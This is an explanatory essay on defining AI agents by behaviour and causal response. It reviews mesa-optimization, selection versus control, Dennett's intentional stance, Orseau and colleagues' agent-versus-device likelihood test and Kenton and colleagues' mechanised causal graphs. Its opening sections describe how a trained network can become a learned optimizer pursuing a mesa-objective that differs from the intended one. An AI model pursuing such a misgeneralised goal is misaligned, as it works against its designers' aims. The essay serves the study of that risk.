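# Defining agents by behaviour and causal response instead of by internal search

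## Why define an agent from the outside?

An agent is a system that pursues goals, such as a person, an animal or a firm. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend, want to know which AI systems are also agents. They usually count a system as an agent if it searches internally over options for one that scores well on some objective. In a smaller body of work, researchers try to identify agents from outside, by what they do or would do if someone changed their circumstances, regardless of the algorithm that produces the behaviour. Three such attempts appeared between 2018 and 2024.

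### How training could produce an optimizer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers choose how to score the network's outputs (with an objective function, called a loss function when lower is better), but they don't set the weights by hand. A learning algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, changes the weights a little at a time to improve the score. The trained network turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label or the view down a corridor into a step left or right.

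The learning algorithm is clearly an optimizer, since it works through possible settings of the weights and keeps the better ones. The network it produces might be an optimizer too. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) examined this possibility at length in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and coined much of the vocabulary for it. They call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and its score the base objective. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer (they give *mesa* as Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*), and whatever it optimizes for is its mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whichever one gradient descent found that did well in the training situations.

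The two objectives can therefore differ. Suppose programmers train a network on mazes and reward it for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. If the network is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may keep its skill at navigating but use it to reach a red object instead of a door. The same paper also offers evolution as an illustration, though only as an analogy. Natural selection favoured reproductive success and produced human brains, yet people sometimes decide not to have children.

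### The internal-search definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through a space of possible "outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar" for elements that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents. An algorithm that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best one qualifies. A bottle cap keeps water in but doesn't qualify, because it runs no algorithm; the person who looked through possible designs for one that would hold water did the optimizing. An image classifier is also usually a product of optimization rather than an optimizer. On this view, a system's behaviour never determines whether it is an optimizer, because that "is a property of its internal structure".

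A system does harm through its behaviour, but one reason to look inside it is that behaviour alone doesn't distinguish optimizers from other objects. "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a system's behavioral objective as the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from its behaviour. Arguably every object has a behavioral objective in this sense. A brick, for example, perfectly optimizes a reward function that gives 1 point for doing what bricks do and 0 for anything else, but describing it this way teaches us nothing about bricks.

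The other reason concerns situations nobody has observed. If a network computes its actions from an objective, it should keep doing so in a new maze, and someone who knows the objective can predict roughly where it will go. The paper's concern was a strong push towards a coherent but unsafe end, and it assumes that search gives a system enough structure for its objectives to be coherent. A footnote acknowledges that this is an assumption, and that it is unclear "whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient." If search is not necessary, a network could reliably head for red objects without any search, and the definition would miss the kind of failure that motivated it.

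The definition is also vaguer than it looks. A network might score four possible moves and output the one with the highest score. If that counts as search, then a classifier that scores a thousand labels and reports the top one also looks like an optimizer, and the definition covers most of machine learning. If it doesn't, someone has to say how many options or steps of lookahead a search requires. The search space raises a similar difficulty, because a network might narrow down a large set of plans all at once without ever forming any single plan as a separate item. The definition gives no test for whether something is "explicitly represented". In some designs an engineer can point to the search. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing system with a tree search built into its architecture. When the search is instead learned through gradient descent, no part of the network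 is labelled as the search.

To apply the definition, one must therefore read an algorithm out of the weights and then decide whether it is an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) acknowledged that both steps were hard, because researchers could interpret little of what neural networks do and "there is no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. In 2021, Evan Hubinger still called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" on the podcast AXRP, and he mentioned Daniel Dennett's intentional stance among the alternatives.

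### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to the 2019 work, Abram Demski says the definition would leave out something important even if someone cleared all this up. He thinks the word "optimizer" covers two different things.

A selection process can produce any option in its search space, find out how good that option is, and try again. Simulated annealing, a standard method that proposes a candidate solution, scores it and moves on to another, is a typical case. Bad candidates waste time but do no other harm, because only the final output matters. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has sensors and can steer, but it flies only one path, and every turn it makes changes which turns remain possible. One can still say that the missile hit a small target out of a large space of possibilities, but the other possibilities never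 happened, so somebody has to specify what they would have been. The missile also need not contain a utility function (a score for outcomes) that an inspector could find.

Demski objects that the internal-search definition includes selection but excludes control. He is happy for it to exclude bottle caps but less happy for it to exclude plants, which he describes as very complex thermostats because they achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings with no apparent internal representation of a target. The definition might also exclude a guided missile, if it tracks its target with a simple model of the world and steers by formula, though he is not sure how real ones work. It includes a chess program, which is a controller because it has to play well throughout each game, but which chooses each move by searching through a great many. It seems to Demski that systems become agent-like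 somewhere before they have such a search inside them. He also thinks a learned controller with no internal search could be severely misaligned, although it would not explicitly plan a betrayal.

He does not claim to have found the one true distinction. By the end of the essay he is considering the idea that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system, both useful for a chess program, and he describes himself as still somewhat confused. But two of his remarks matter for what follows. He says control is "more externally defined", meaning that only a controller's effectiveness counts and what goes on inside it is irrelevant. He also speculates that someone could invent a measure of "control power" on which bottle caps score very low and thermostats score high, with or without search, which is close to a specification for an outside definition.

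### The intentional stance

The outside definitions have their philosophical root in *Intentional Systems*, where Dennett (1971) asked how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. One method is to trace the machine's electrical states using the laws of physics, which he called the physical stance. Another is to assume that the machine works as designed and follow its program, which he called the design stance. Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complicated for either. An opponent can instead work out the best move, given the rules, the goal of winning and the information the machine has, and expect the machine to make it. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

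Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes how to predict an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs the object ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. The prediction is that the object will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its neurons.

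In 1971 Dennett used "intentional system" to mean any system whose behaviour a person can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them. By 1981 he went further and argued that any system for which this strategy yields many reliable predictions is a believer in the fullest sense. People are free to choose whether to use the strategy, but how well it works is an objective fact.

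The brick is still a problem, and Dennett raises it himself using a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. We would predict that it stays put, and it does. Dennett answers that the intentional stance adds nothing here, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit that knowledge. For people, animals and chess computers, the stance gives predictions that we can't practically get any other way.

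The later mathematics builds on this answer, which turns the question of whether a system is an agent into whether a description in terms of goals predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives the example of an animal that seeks food in many different ways, set off by different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and only these. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get some. A thermostat, by contrast, has only one way to warm a room, and an engineer can describe it completely without mentioning what it wants.

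Judging a system by its behaviour sometimes gives a different answer from inspecting its internals. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, the go-playing program. With the program's tree search switched off, this network only reacts to the board, yet it still plays at a high level. A mechanical description of it is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at go" is a few words long and explains much of the same behaviour. The internal-search definition would probably exclude this network, but the intentional stance fits it very well.

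### The concepts the definitions share

Judging between competing descriptions requires some tools, and a simple example can introduce most of them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with a piece of cheese that is equally likely to be to the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves one way or the other.

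A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each possible input. This mouse's policy might be to move towards the cheese with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2, whichever side the cheese is on.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes the system supposedly favours. If getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, the mouse's policy has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1, and one that moved at random would score 0.

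Most systems of interest make many choices in a row. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Orseau and colleagues use a grid of squares with coloured balloons at fixed positions. The state is the moving object's row and column, the actions are up, down, left and right, and the reward is 1 for reaching the chosen balloon and 0 everywhere else. For a known goal, a computer can work out the best moves from every square. An observer who suspects that the object is trying to reach the red balloon can then compare its moves with the best ones for that goal.

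A *causal graph* shows which variables directly influence which others. The mouse's graph has three variables: the position of the cheese, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. An arrow runs from the position to the move because the mouse looks at where the cheese is before moving. Arrows also run from the position and the move to the result.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside the model and leaves everything else to run as before. This differs from observing the variable. If an onlooker sees the mouse go right, the cheese is probably on the right, since the mouse tends to follow it, and the chance that the mouse gets it is 0.8. If the experimenter instead puts the mouse on the right-hand square, wherever the cheese is, the mouse's position carries no information about the cheese, and the chance is 0.5. An experimenter can also intervene on a rule instead of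 a single event. In a similar example in *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) start with cheese that is on the right 90 per cent of the time, change this to 10 per cent, and ask whether a mouse that is aware of the change would adopt a different policy.

Finally, we can score predictions by the *likelihood* of the observed behaviour under a hypothesis, which is the probability the hypothesis assigns to that behaviour. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese in four runs out of five. The hypothesis "towards it with probability 0.8" gives that sequence a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.082. The hypothesis "it moves at random" gives it 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. These products become very small for long records, so researchers take natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The *log-likelihood* per run is about −0.50 for the first hypothesis and −0.69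 for the second, and the value closer to zero indicates the better prediction.

Orseau and colleagues consider a system probably an agent when its recorded behaviour is more likely under descriptions that name a goal than under descriptions that map inputs directly to outputs. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. MacDermott and colleagues call a system goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its actions better than chance by assuming it pursues that function, however well or badly.

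In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues asked when training produces optimizers and called the conditions "very poorly understood". To find out how common learned optimizers are, researchers need a way to recognise one. Definitions based on behaviour and causal response can classify a system as an agent without anyone having to read an algorithm out of its weights, but it is unclear whether the systems they identify are the learned optimizers that people were worried about.

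## Can an observer compute the probability that something is an agent?

Orseau and colleagues showed that an observer can compute the probability that a system is an agent, after specifying how agents and non-agents behave. Their test compares whether the system's recorded behaviour is better explained as that of an agent pursuing some goal well or that of a *device*, their word for a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn".

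The observer doesn't know the goal or the mapping beforehand, so each explanation is a *mixture*. This is a weighted average of the likelihoods of many specific hypotheses, and the weights (the *prior*) express how plausible each hypothesis was before any evidence came in. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then reduces to

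P(agent | record) = L(agent) / (L(agent) + L(device))

where L is the likelihood of the record under each mixture. If the record is three times as likely under the agent mixture, the probability that the system is an agent (the *posterior*) is 0.75.

Orseau and colleagues present devices as the counterpart of Dennett's physical stance. A list of reflexes seems closer to his design stance, because it describes how a thing works without tracing any physics, but the calculation is the same either way.

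### The two mixtures

Orseau and colleagues' balloon grid has walls, a moving yellow triangle, and four balloons, which are red, green, blue and magenta.

A device on this grid reacts only to its *context*, which consists of its last move and the kind of cell it now faces. There are four possible last moves and six kinds of cell (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons), so there are 24 contexts. A device that always makes the same move in the same context is one of 4²⁴ possibilities, more than 280 trillion. Orseau and colleagues also allow for noise, so each context has its own probabilities for the four moves. They average over all possible values of those probabilities without favouring any, which gives a closed formula for each context:

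L(context) = (A − 1)! × T₁! × … × T_A! / (T + A − 1)!

Here A is the number of available moves, T is the number of times the system was in that context, and T₁ to T_A are the numbers of times it made each move there. The device likelihood is the product over all contexts.

For example, suppose a system was in one context ten times and moved up nine times and left once. There are 286 ways to divide ten moves among four directions, and the averaging makes them all equally likely. The single left move could have come at any of ten points, so the likelihood of the observed sequence is 1/286 × 1/10 = 1/2860.

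For agents, Orseau and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring a goal from behaviour. For each balloon, a computer works out the best moves from every square. A real pursuer makes mistakes, so the hypothesis is that the system follows an *epsilon-greedy* policy: it makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Nobody knows ε, so they average over all values from 0 to 1. If every step has exactly one best move, and the system misses it m times in T moves, the likelihood for one goal is

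L(goal) = (1 / (A − 1))^m × m! × (T − m)! / (T + 1)!

The agent likelihood is the average of this over the four balloons, each with weight 1/4.

### A worked example

Suppose the triangle makes ten moves, and nine of them are the single best move for reaching the red balloon. If we ignore the other three goals, the agent likelihood is

1/4 × 1/3 × 1/11 × 1/10 = 1/1320.

The 1/4 is the prior for the red balloon. The 1/11 is the probability of exactly one mistake, because averaging over ε makes every number of mistakes from zero to ten equally likely. The 1/10 is the probability that the mistake happened at that particular step, and the 1/3 is the probability that it was that particular wrong move out of the three possible.

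The device likelihood depends on how many contexts the triangle passed through. If it was already travelling up an open corridor, went up nine more times and then turned left, all ten moves fall in one context. The device likelihood is then the 1/2860 from above, and the probability of an agent is about 0.68. If the ten moves instead fall in ten different contexts, the formula gives 1/4 for each, so the device likelihood is 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million, and the probability of an agent rises to about 0.999. With two contexts of five moves each, the probability of an agent is 0.92.

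The triangle follows the goal equally well in all these cases, making nine good moves out of ten. But in the corridor a device needs only one reflex, "keep going up", while in the last example, with ten contexts, it needs ten unrelated reflexes that all happen to lead to the red balloon. A goal is the better explanation when it replaces many separate reflexes, as with Bennett's animal, which seeks food in many different ways.

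### Results on the grid

The table gives the negative log-likelihood for each sample trajectory that Orseau and colleagues report. Lower numbers mean better predictions. A gap of d between two numbers corresponds to odds of e^d to 1, which gives the last column.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, about 290 million to 1 |
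| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps (the shortest path takes 36) | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, about 110 billion to 1 |
| Changes goal midway, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| The same moves, if agents may not switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, about a trillion to 1 |
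| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

(For wall-following, the paper prints a log posterior of 17.24, although its own two likelihoods imply 25.46. The device is far ahead on either figure.)

Most of this agrees with common sense. Circling is easy to describe as a few reflexes, and the goal of reaching a balloon doesn't explain it. The detour is more interesting because the triangle is still classified as an agent even though it takes almost twice as many steps as it needs. Orseau and colleagues say that reaching the blue balloon at all is difficult enough to make up for the wasted moves.

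They comment that a person might be tempted to say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls". The test could not have found that goal, because the four goals on their list are all balloons. But adding it would probably not change the result. In open space almost every move avoids the walls equally well, so the goal does little to predict which move the wall-follower will make.

The goal-switching case shows that the result depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer includes. The triangle sets off towards one balloon, turns before reaching it and goes to the green one. This path is a very inefficient way to pursue any single balloon, so the device explanation is far more probable if agents cannot change goals. Orseau and colleagues then allow agents to switch: at step t, an agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise picks a different one. For the same moves, the agent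 explanation is now overwhelmingly more probable. If the system never switches, including this option lowers the log-probability of the agent explanation only slightly, by at most the logarithm of t + 1. It also lets the observer track the probability of each goal as the triangle moves. The green balloon becomes clearly the most probable goal only after the triangle passes the entrance to the middle corridor.

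The random walk exposes a weakness in the test. Guessing every move with probability 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either explanation. But the test can't return "neither", and the device's posterior of 0.92 looks high but means only that the agent explanation did slightly worse. The result also depends on which goals we include. Suppose we add a fifth goal under which all outcomes are equally good. On the usual version of the epsilon-greedy rule, an agent with this goal makes each move with probability 1/4, so it scores 138.6, plus 1.6 for being one goal among five. The total of 140.2 is better than the device's 141.64, so the test would now classify the random walker as an agent with no preference among outcomes.

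Two features of the set-up favour the agent explanation. First, devices respond only to the cell in front of them, whereas a computer that knows the triangle's exact position and the whole map works out the best moves for each goal. This difference matters little for a short path that crosses each square once, because a device that could detect its position would have to learn a separate reflex for every square. If the triangle repeated its path a hundred times, such a device would soon predict its moves very well. Second, the observer chose the four goals by hand, and the balloons are the obvious goals on that grid.

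The simulator lets an experimenter send the triangle along any sequence of moves, so these results show that the formulas agree with what a person would say about some chosen paths, not that the test can pick out agents among trained systems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that Orseau and colleagues used only small gridworlds.

### Mistakes and false beliefs

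The epsilon-greedy rule models an agent as choosing either the best move or a random one. This is a crude model of error because it treats all wrong moves alike. Bad chess players overlook the opponent's reply and play moves that only look good. Their errors are evidence that they are trying to win, but the rule treats them only as noise.

It also leaves out beliefs, which Dennett's method relied on as much as desires. On Orseau and colleagues' grid, every agent knows where everything is. A triangle that heads straight for where a balloon used to be would look like a poor pursuer of every balloon, although an onlooker who knew its history could easily predict its path. MacDermott and colleagues later replaced the epsilon-greedy rule with a maximum-entropy model of behaviour, in which large mistakes are less likely than small ones.

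An observer has to assume something about how agents fail to achieve their goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) splits behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. It proves that if a person's behaviour fits a planner that pursues some reward, it fits a reversed planner with the negative of that reward equally well, and the second description is about as simple as the first. Someone walking to a café may want coffee and be good at getting it, or hate coffee and be consistently bad at avoiding it. An observer can't choose between these explanations by simplicity alone. Orseau and colleagues avoid most of this problem by fixing the planner in advance, but the resulting model fits some real agents badly.

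### Which mechanisms and goals are plausible?

For a general test, the observer needs a prior over every possible goal and mechanism. One candidate comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes how the theory treats hypotheses as programs for a universal computer, which can simulate any other computer. A program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves its weight.

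With this prior, the distinction between agents and devices starts to break down, because a program can contain a planner. For example, if the hypothesis is that a system wants the red balloon, a programmer can write a general-purpose planner and append a description of that goal. The resulting program maps inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device, and it behaves exactly as the agent would. If the planner takes c bits, the program is c bits longer than the description of the goal. Every agent therefore has a matching device with 2⁻ᶜ times its weight, and the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2ᶜ to 1, however much behaviour is observed and however purposeful it looks. This limit is high if c is several hundred, but c depends on the programming language and is close to zero in a language with a built-in planner.

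Orseau and colleagues therefore turn to a *speed prior* for devices, which also penalises slow programs. In Filan and colleagues' version, a program of length n and running time t has weight 2⁻ⁿ/t. A device that contains a planner is now penalised for the time it spends planning. If it checks all 4¹⁰ (about a million) sequences of ten moves, its weight falls by a factor of at least a million. It could look up the answers in a stored table instead, but then the program would be long. The agent hypothesis avoids both penalties because it assumes the best moves for a goal without counting the program or time needed to find them. Under this prior, calling something an agent is worthwhile when its goal is short but its behaviour would be long to write down or slow to compute.

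This creates the opposite problem, because any device can now pass for an agent whose goal is to do exactly what the device does. The brick, for example, perfectly optimizes for behaving like a brick. Such a goal takes about as many bits to describe as the device itself, but running time counts only against devices, so a slow device is more probable as an agent than as a device. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that with this prior "everything may look like an agent". They suggest compensating by lowering the weight of an n-bit goal from 2⁻ⁿ to 2⁻²ⁿ.

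They offer this penalty only as an example and don't derive it, but some arithmetic shows its effect. A device of n bits that runs for t steps has weight 2⁻ⁿ/t, while the impostor goal "do what this device does" has a weight of at most about 2⁻²ⁿ. The device keeps the higher weight unless it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, which is over 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program. The penalty therefore stops the impostors, but it also applies to real goals. If "reach the magenta balloon" takes 50 bits to write, the doubling lowers its weight by another 50 bits, and the straight run to that balloon put the agent ahead by only about 10. A longer record could make up the difference, since the penalty is fixed while the evidence keeps growing.

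Whether the doubling is a handicap depends on which speed prior the observer uses for devices. Filan and colleagues prove that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of 2⁻²ⁿ/t over programs, so it already doubles the penalty for length. An observer who used this prior for devices and doubled the penalty for goals would treat both alike, and the problem of slow impostors would return.

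No one can run the fully general test. Solomonoff's prior is incomputable, and Filan and colleagues prove that neither speed prior is computable in polynomial time, the usual threshold for a practical algorithm. On the grid, Orseau and colleagues weighted all contexts equally and all four goals equally, so the trajectories provide no evidence about which general prior is right.

Long records raise another difficulty, because a trained network is itself a program of finite length. Suppose a network always makes the same move in the same situation, and one in ten of its moves is wrong for its goal. With four possible moves, the best epsilon-greedy hypothesis needs about 0.63 bits per move on average to encode these errors. An exact copy of the network predicts the errors too, so it needs no further bits per move, but the network itself must be described once. If that takes a million bits, the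 two descriptions are equally long after about 1.6 million moves (ignoring running time and the length of the goal). From then on, the device explanation is better than the agent explanation. The network hasn't changed, so a high probability of agency partly reflects how little the observer has seen compared with the size of the mechanism.

Later work has tried to avoid comparing two classes. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent with beliefs and goals. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the whole state.) This requires no list of devices, but someone has to match the system's internal states to beliefs, so the test needs more than external behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) returns to using only external behaviour and doesn't try to separate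 agents from non-agents. It treats the intentional stance as optional and accepts that one system may have many interpretations as an agent.

### When there is little to compress

Kenton and colleagues interpret the test in terms of compression, so that a system is an agent if a goal gives a much shorter description of its behaviour. They object that when a system can behave in only a few ways, such as making a single yes-or-no choice, every policy already has a very short description that a goal can't shorten.

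We can test the objection on the mouse from earlier, with cheese on its left or its right. If the observer sees one run, each move has probability 1/2 under the hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese, averaged over ε. The device formula with two moves also gives 1/2, so the posterior is 0.5 whatever the mouse does, as the objection implies.

More runs can raise the probability of an agent, but how much depends on how the device formula handles noise. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese ten times out of ten, five times on each side. The agent likelihood is 1/11, the device likelihood is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, and the probability of an agent is 0.77. Here the device formula estimates separate error rates for cheese on the left and cheese on the right, while the agent has a single ε. If devices also have a single error rate, only four mappings remain: go to the cheese, go away from it, always go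 left, and always go right. "Go away" with an error rate of 100 per cent is the same as "go to the cheese" with no errors, so half the devices give the record the same likelihood as the goal does. The odds in favour of an agent then never exceed 2 to 1, however many such runs we observe.

The objection is correct for very small problems, but it weakens quickly as they grow. With k situations and two moves in each, there are 2ᵏ mappings, and by the same reasoning the odds for a goal that picks out one best move in every situation can reach 2ᵏ⁻¹ to 1. With twenty situations, that is about 500,000 to 1. The limitation therefore matters most for causal diagrams with one or two decisions, like those Kenton and colleagues draw, and much less for a go program or a language model.

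### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues also object that if we consider only what a system actually does, we may classify something as an agent because of an accident. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, which makes its size optimal for stopping the water. Filan had used a similar object in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* to argue for looking inside the system, and he holds that "agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

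An observer can apply Orseau and colleagues' formulas to the rock by treating its size as a single move. Suppose there are 100 possible sizes and only one fits the pipe. The device likelihood is 1/100. If "block this pipe" is one of four goals on the observer's list, the agent likelihood is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the probability that the rock is an agent is 0.93. If the observer instead lists one goal for each of the 100 sizes, the agent likelihood is 1/100 and the probability is 0.5. The first probability is higher because the observer's list was short and included the goal that matched the rock's size.

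It isn't obvious how long the list of candidate goals should be. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) calls this a demarcation problem and gives the example of a tennis player, who might aim to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin or within a certain number of minutes. A prior that favours goals with shorter descriptions would help with the rock. Its fit is a one-in-a-hundred coincidence, which gives less than 7 bits of evidence, and any realistic description of "stop the water in this pipe" is longer than that. Under such a prior, a single lucky fit shouldn't be enough to classify a rock as an agent unless the fit is extremely good.

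Moving objects are harder to dismiss because each move adds evidence. If an object on the grid can only go up, and the red balloon is at the top of its column, then after ten moves the agent likelihood is at least 1/44 and the device likelihood is 1/286, so the probability of an agent is at least 0.87. After thirty moves it is at least 0.98. All thirty moves happen because the object can only go up, but each is also the best move towards the balloon. Here the test does what Kenton and colleagues say it will, and watching for longer makes the error larger.

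A more varied record corrects this. Suppose someone tries the same rock in ten pipes of different widths and it fits one of them. The rock has no senses, so all ten trials belong to one context, and its size is the same in all of them. The device explanation is now ahead by about nine million to one, even with "block this pipe" on a list of only four goals. Orseau and colleagues' formulas can therefore expose an accidentally optimal system if the record includes situations in which its behaviour is not optimal. But the formulas don't require such a record, and a rock that stays in its pipe never produces one. Kenton and colleagues' definition, by contrast, makes changing the situation part of the test.

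## Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe. Kenton and colleagues turned this idea into experiments for finding agents, and proved that the experiments give the right answer under certain assumptions.

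### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can't see the cheese, but it knows how often the cheese is on each side. The floor is icy, so when the mouse chooses a side, it ends up there with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise.

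A mouse that chooses to go right can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or it can slip left and find the cheese there, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Its total chance is 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses to go left. The table shows how these chances change if an experimenter alters the ice, the cheese or both.

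| Mouse ends up where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Chance if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The ordinary causal graph is the same in all four rows. The mouse's choice influences its position, which influences whether it gets the cheese. The graph doesn't show that the mouse would choose differently if the cheese moved, because neither the mouse's rule for choosing nor the probabilities are variables in it.

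Kenton and colleagues therefore give each ordinary variable, which they call an *object-level* variable, a *mechanism variable* that fixes how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of the result is how often the cheese is on each side. The mechanism of the mouse's choice is its decision rule. The enlarged graph, called a *mechanised causal graph*, has an arrow from each mechanism to the variable it governs and can also have arrows between mechanisms.

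Agents can be identified from the arrows between mechanisms. Suppose the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1, and lets the mouse find out. The mouse would now get the cheese only 30 per cent of the time by going right, so an informed mouse switches to the left. Its decision rule has responded to the cheese mechanism, and an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule represents this response. There is a similar arrow from the ice mechanism to the decision rule. No arrows run the other way, since changing the mouse's habits doesn't change the ice or the cheese.

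These arrows point in the opposite direction to the ordinary ones. The mouse chooses before the result occurs, but the mechanism that determines the result influences the rule by which the mouse chooses. Kenton and colleagues note that this fits Scott Garrabrant's idea that an agent is a way for the future to influence the past through the agent's model of the future.

The mouse makes only one choice between two options, but its response to the cheese is easy to detect if the experimenter chooses suitable changes. Lowering the probability of cheese on the right from 0.9 to 0.6 would not reveal the response, because the mouse would still do better by choosing right, where it would get the cheese 55 per cent of the time.

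### Changing an event or changing a rule

An experimenter can intervene on this system at two levels. An *object-level intervention*, such as putting the mouse on the right-hand square, sets a variable in one run, after the mouse has settled on its rule. The mouse has no chance to change its rule in response.

A *mechanism intervention* changes how a variable comes about, and the system can learn of the change before it settles on a policy. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the mouse plays the game repeatedly and can adapt only between runs. The experimenter makes the ice more slippery in every run, waits until the mouse has stopped learning, and then observes its behaviour. Measuring the mouse's new policy exactly would take infinitely many runs, but a large number gives a good estimate.

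An experimenter can tell a person about a change, but a mouse has to discover it. If a system doesn't respond, the experimenter can't immediately conclude that it isn't an agent, because it may not have noticed the change or may need longer to learn.

### What the mouse cares about

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues separate the two with a *structural mechanism intervention*, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. For example, an experimenter could toss a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. A mouse that knew this would have no reason to adapt to the ice.

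This leads to the definition of a *terminal* arrow. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting any other object-level variable.
- V's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism once the experimenter has stopped V from affecting any other object-level variable.

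The first condition tests whether W matters for its own sake. The arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule fails, because the mouse ignores the ice once its own position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule passes, because getting the cheese has no further effects in this graph to cut.

The second condition tests whether V responds because of what it can achieve. If the floor carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, an optimal mouse has no reason to adapt its choice to the cheese. Purely physical responses persist even when their effects are removed. Suppose a heavier cheese dispenser tilts the floor and makes the mouse slip more often. The ice mechanism then responds to the cheese mechanism, but it would do so even if the mouse's position had no effect on anything. The arrow is therefore not terminal, and the floor doesn't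 count as an agent.

### From experiments to agents

Algorithm 1 turns experimental results into a mechanised causal graph with the terminal arrows marked. It starts with *leave-one-out* discovery. To find out whether W directly influences V, the experimenter fixes every other variable, changes W, and checks whether V's probabilities change. If they do for any setting of the other variables, the algorithm draws an arrow from W to V. It repeats this for every pair, treating object-level variables and mechanisms alike. The other variables have to stay fixed because their effects can cancel W's. In the last row of the table, the ice and the cheese both change, and the mouse goes right as before.

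The algorithm then sorts the arrows into those between object-level variables, those between mechanisms, and those from a mechanism to the variable it governs. If it finds any other kind of arrow, it stops with an error. Otherwise, it runs the two cutting tests on each arrow between mechanisms.

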